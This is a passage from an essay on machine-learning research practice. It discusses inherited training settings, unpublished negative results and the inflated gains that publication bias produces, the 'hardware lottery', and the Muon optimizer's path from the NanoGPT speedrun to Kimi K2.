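They also had no guidance on when to change it. The largest GPT-3 model processed 3.2 million tokens per step, so 20 steps covered 64 million tokens. The smallest batches in Porian and colleagues' study of the 2020 scaling rule had about 41,000 tokens, so 20 steps covered less than a million. The same β2 setting therefore averaged over about 78 times less text. Porian and colleagues found that they had to tune β2 for small batches, and this was one of the corrections that brought their exponent close to 0.5.

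Warm-up length is another inherited setting. In Hugging Face's table of eight models, six raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps, although they range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. This seems harmless in long runs, since Hugging Face found that a longer warm-up generally made no difference. But a fixed warm-up was one of the errors that skewed Kaplan and colleagues' small runs, so a default that works in large models can still distort the small experiments researchers use to plan them.

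Some untested or unpublished choices are affordable to check. DeepSeek changed its learning rate schedule for V2 and V3 without publishing tests. Hugging Face tested a similar choice before training SmolLM3, comparing the usual cosine curve with two schedules that hold the rate constant and lower it only at the end. All three gave about the same final performance. The three runs, each training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, together took roughly 900 GPU-hours, or $1,800.

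Explanations can also spread untested. Batch normalisation, a method introduced in 2015, rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Its inventors suggested it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes in the distribution of those numbers, but they didn't say how to measure such changes. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that another paper from the same year already called the problem "well known". Later work suggests the explanation may be wrong. The method still works, but a researcher who believed the explanation could easily have spent months trying to reduce the shift in other ways.

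### Failures that nobody publishes

Hugging Face says that published accounts of model training "only show what worked". Leaving out what failed makes the published record misleading even if every paper in it is honest.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Their tests correctly pass 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly pass 5% of the others, which makes 80 real successes and 45 false ones. If they publish only the ideas that pass, 36% of the published results are wrong, and readers cannot see the 875 failures.

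The published gains will also be too large. Suppose a method truly adds half a point, scores have a standard deviation of half a point across seeds, and researchers train one model with the method and one without it. The difference between the two scores then has to exceed about 1.4 points to count as significant. If only significant gains are published, every published gain will be about 2.8 times the true gain or more.

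*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) argues that leaving failures unpublished also wastes compute, because other teams repeat them. The 14-run comparison of optimizers proposed earlier would cost about $115,000. If ten companies each ran a test like that on a method that didn't work, publishing the first failure could have saved the other nine about $1 million in total. Negative results can also lead to new methods. In 1994 researchers showed that error signals tend to fade in networks that read long sequences, and three years later others designed the LSTM to deal with this.

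A common objection to negative results is that the method may have failed only because the researchers chose bad settings or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that a success can also depend on lucky settings. That is true, but showing that a method can't help takes a search through many settings, while one good setting is enough to show that it can. A convincing negative result may therefore need more compute than a positive one, and it will usually earn the researchers less credit.

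Karl and colleagues suggest that a failure everyone expected is usually not worth publishing, except perhaps when it took immense effort to demonstrate. Failures in very large models would often qualify for this exception.

Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to publishing failures. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic study which found that publishing them is best for both society and the competing researchers when competition isn't too fierce. Competition among AI companies is very fierce, and a company that publishes a failed experiment saves its rivals the cost of repeating it. Workshops for negative results exist, but they mostly attract academics, who can't afford the largest experiments. Hugging Face and Marin are unusual in describing expensive mistakes in detail.

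### Ideas that suit the available machines

Some ideas look like failures because researchers can't test them properly on the computers they have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Researchers began training them on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics, only in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

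The same thing could be happening to other ideas now. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. If an idea runs ten times slower than its baseline, every seed and every tuning run takes ten times as much chip time. Designing a chip for such an idea took two to three years and $30 to $80 million when Hooker wrote, so manufacturers prefer to design for models that people already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage in repeated steps, because current chips are better suited to Transformers.

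Software can also limit the choice of architecture. Hugging Face made SmolLM3 a dense model mainly because phones have limited memory, but also because its training software didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing algorithms for chips still in development helps create a market for them. This seems more realistic for small changes to current designs than for completely different ones, since a manufacturer needs customers who will buy the chip for years.

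Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on other hardware. Gundlach and colleagues partly answer this question for LSTMs. They compared LSTMs with Transformers by FLOP instead of time, and Transformers still did better, so hardware probably wasn't the only reason Transformers won. But Transformers had also been tuned for more years, which may be partly because they ran well on GPUs.

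### What Muon's adoption shows

Adoption also tests a finding, because a company that uses a bad optimizer in its main training run can lose millions of dollars, whereas a researcher who publishes an exaggerated speedup loses little. The optimizer Muon, for example, went from a small public competition to some of the largest open models in less than a year.

The competition was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The original program took 45 minutes, which cost $12 at the usual price of compute. Each record-holder's code is public and becomes the baseline for the next attempt. Keller Jordan, who ran the competition, introduced Muon there in October 2024 and set a new record.

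This format makes it hard to win by comparing a method with a badly tuned baseline. If AdamW had only needed a better learning rate, anyone could have taken the record by changing it. An earlier entry had already gained time that way. The format is also cheap enough for students to check the results. But it tests one small model on one collection of text, so it can't show whether an advantage holds for larger models.

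In February 2025 Moonshot AI released Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, trained with a version of Muon that added weight decay and adjusted the size of updates. The company reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, more than the 1.1 to 1.4 times that later comparisons found. That July it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K2 used a variant called MuonClip, which keeps certain values in the attention layers from growing too large. In Hugging Face's late 2025 list of the optimizers behind well-known language models, every model used AdamW except Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which used Muon.

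Kimi K2 shows that a version of Muon can train a very large model successfully, which no small competition could have established. It doesn't show that Muon made the model better, because Moonshot published no matching model trained with AdamW. By the 6ND estimate, a second run would take 3e24 FLOP and cost about $4.1 million, which a company that already has a good model has little reason to pay.

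Moonshot may have had other reasons to choose Muon. K2 processed 67 million tokens per step, and Hugging Face suggests that Muon's tolerance for large batches may be a key reason developers adopt it. Large batches let more chips work at once, so a company might prefer Muon even if it didn't reduce the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss.

The number of companies using a method can also be misleading. If Z.ai chose Muon mainly because it had worked for Moonshot, its choice adds little independent evidence that Muon is better than AdamW, although its successful run shows that Muon works in a second model. The count also leaves out any companies that tried Muon privately and gave up.

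AdamW's popularity is just as hard to interpret, because many teams that use it may never have compared it with Muon. The Hugging Face engineer who wrote about optimizers half-jokingly attributed AdamW's popularity to laziness, and added that others might point to its long record and the cost of testing a replacement in very long runs.
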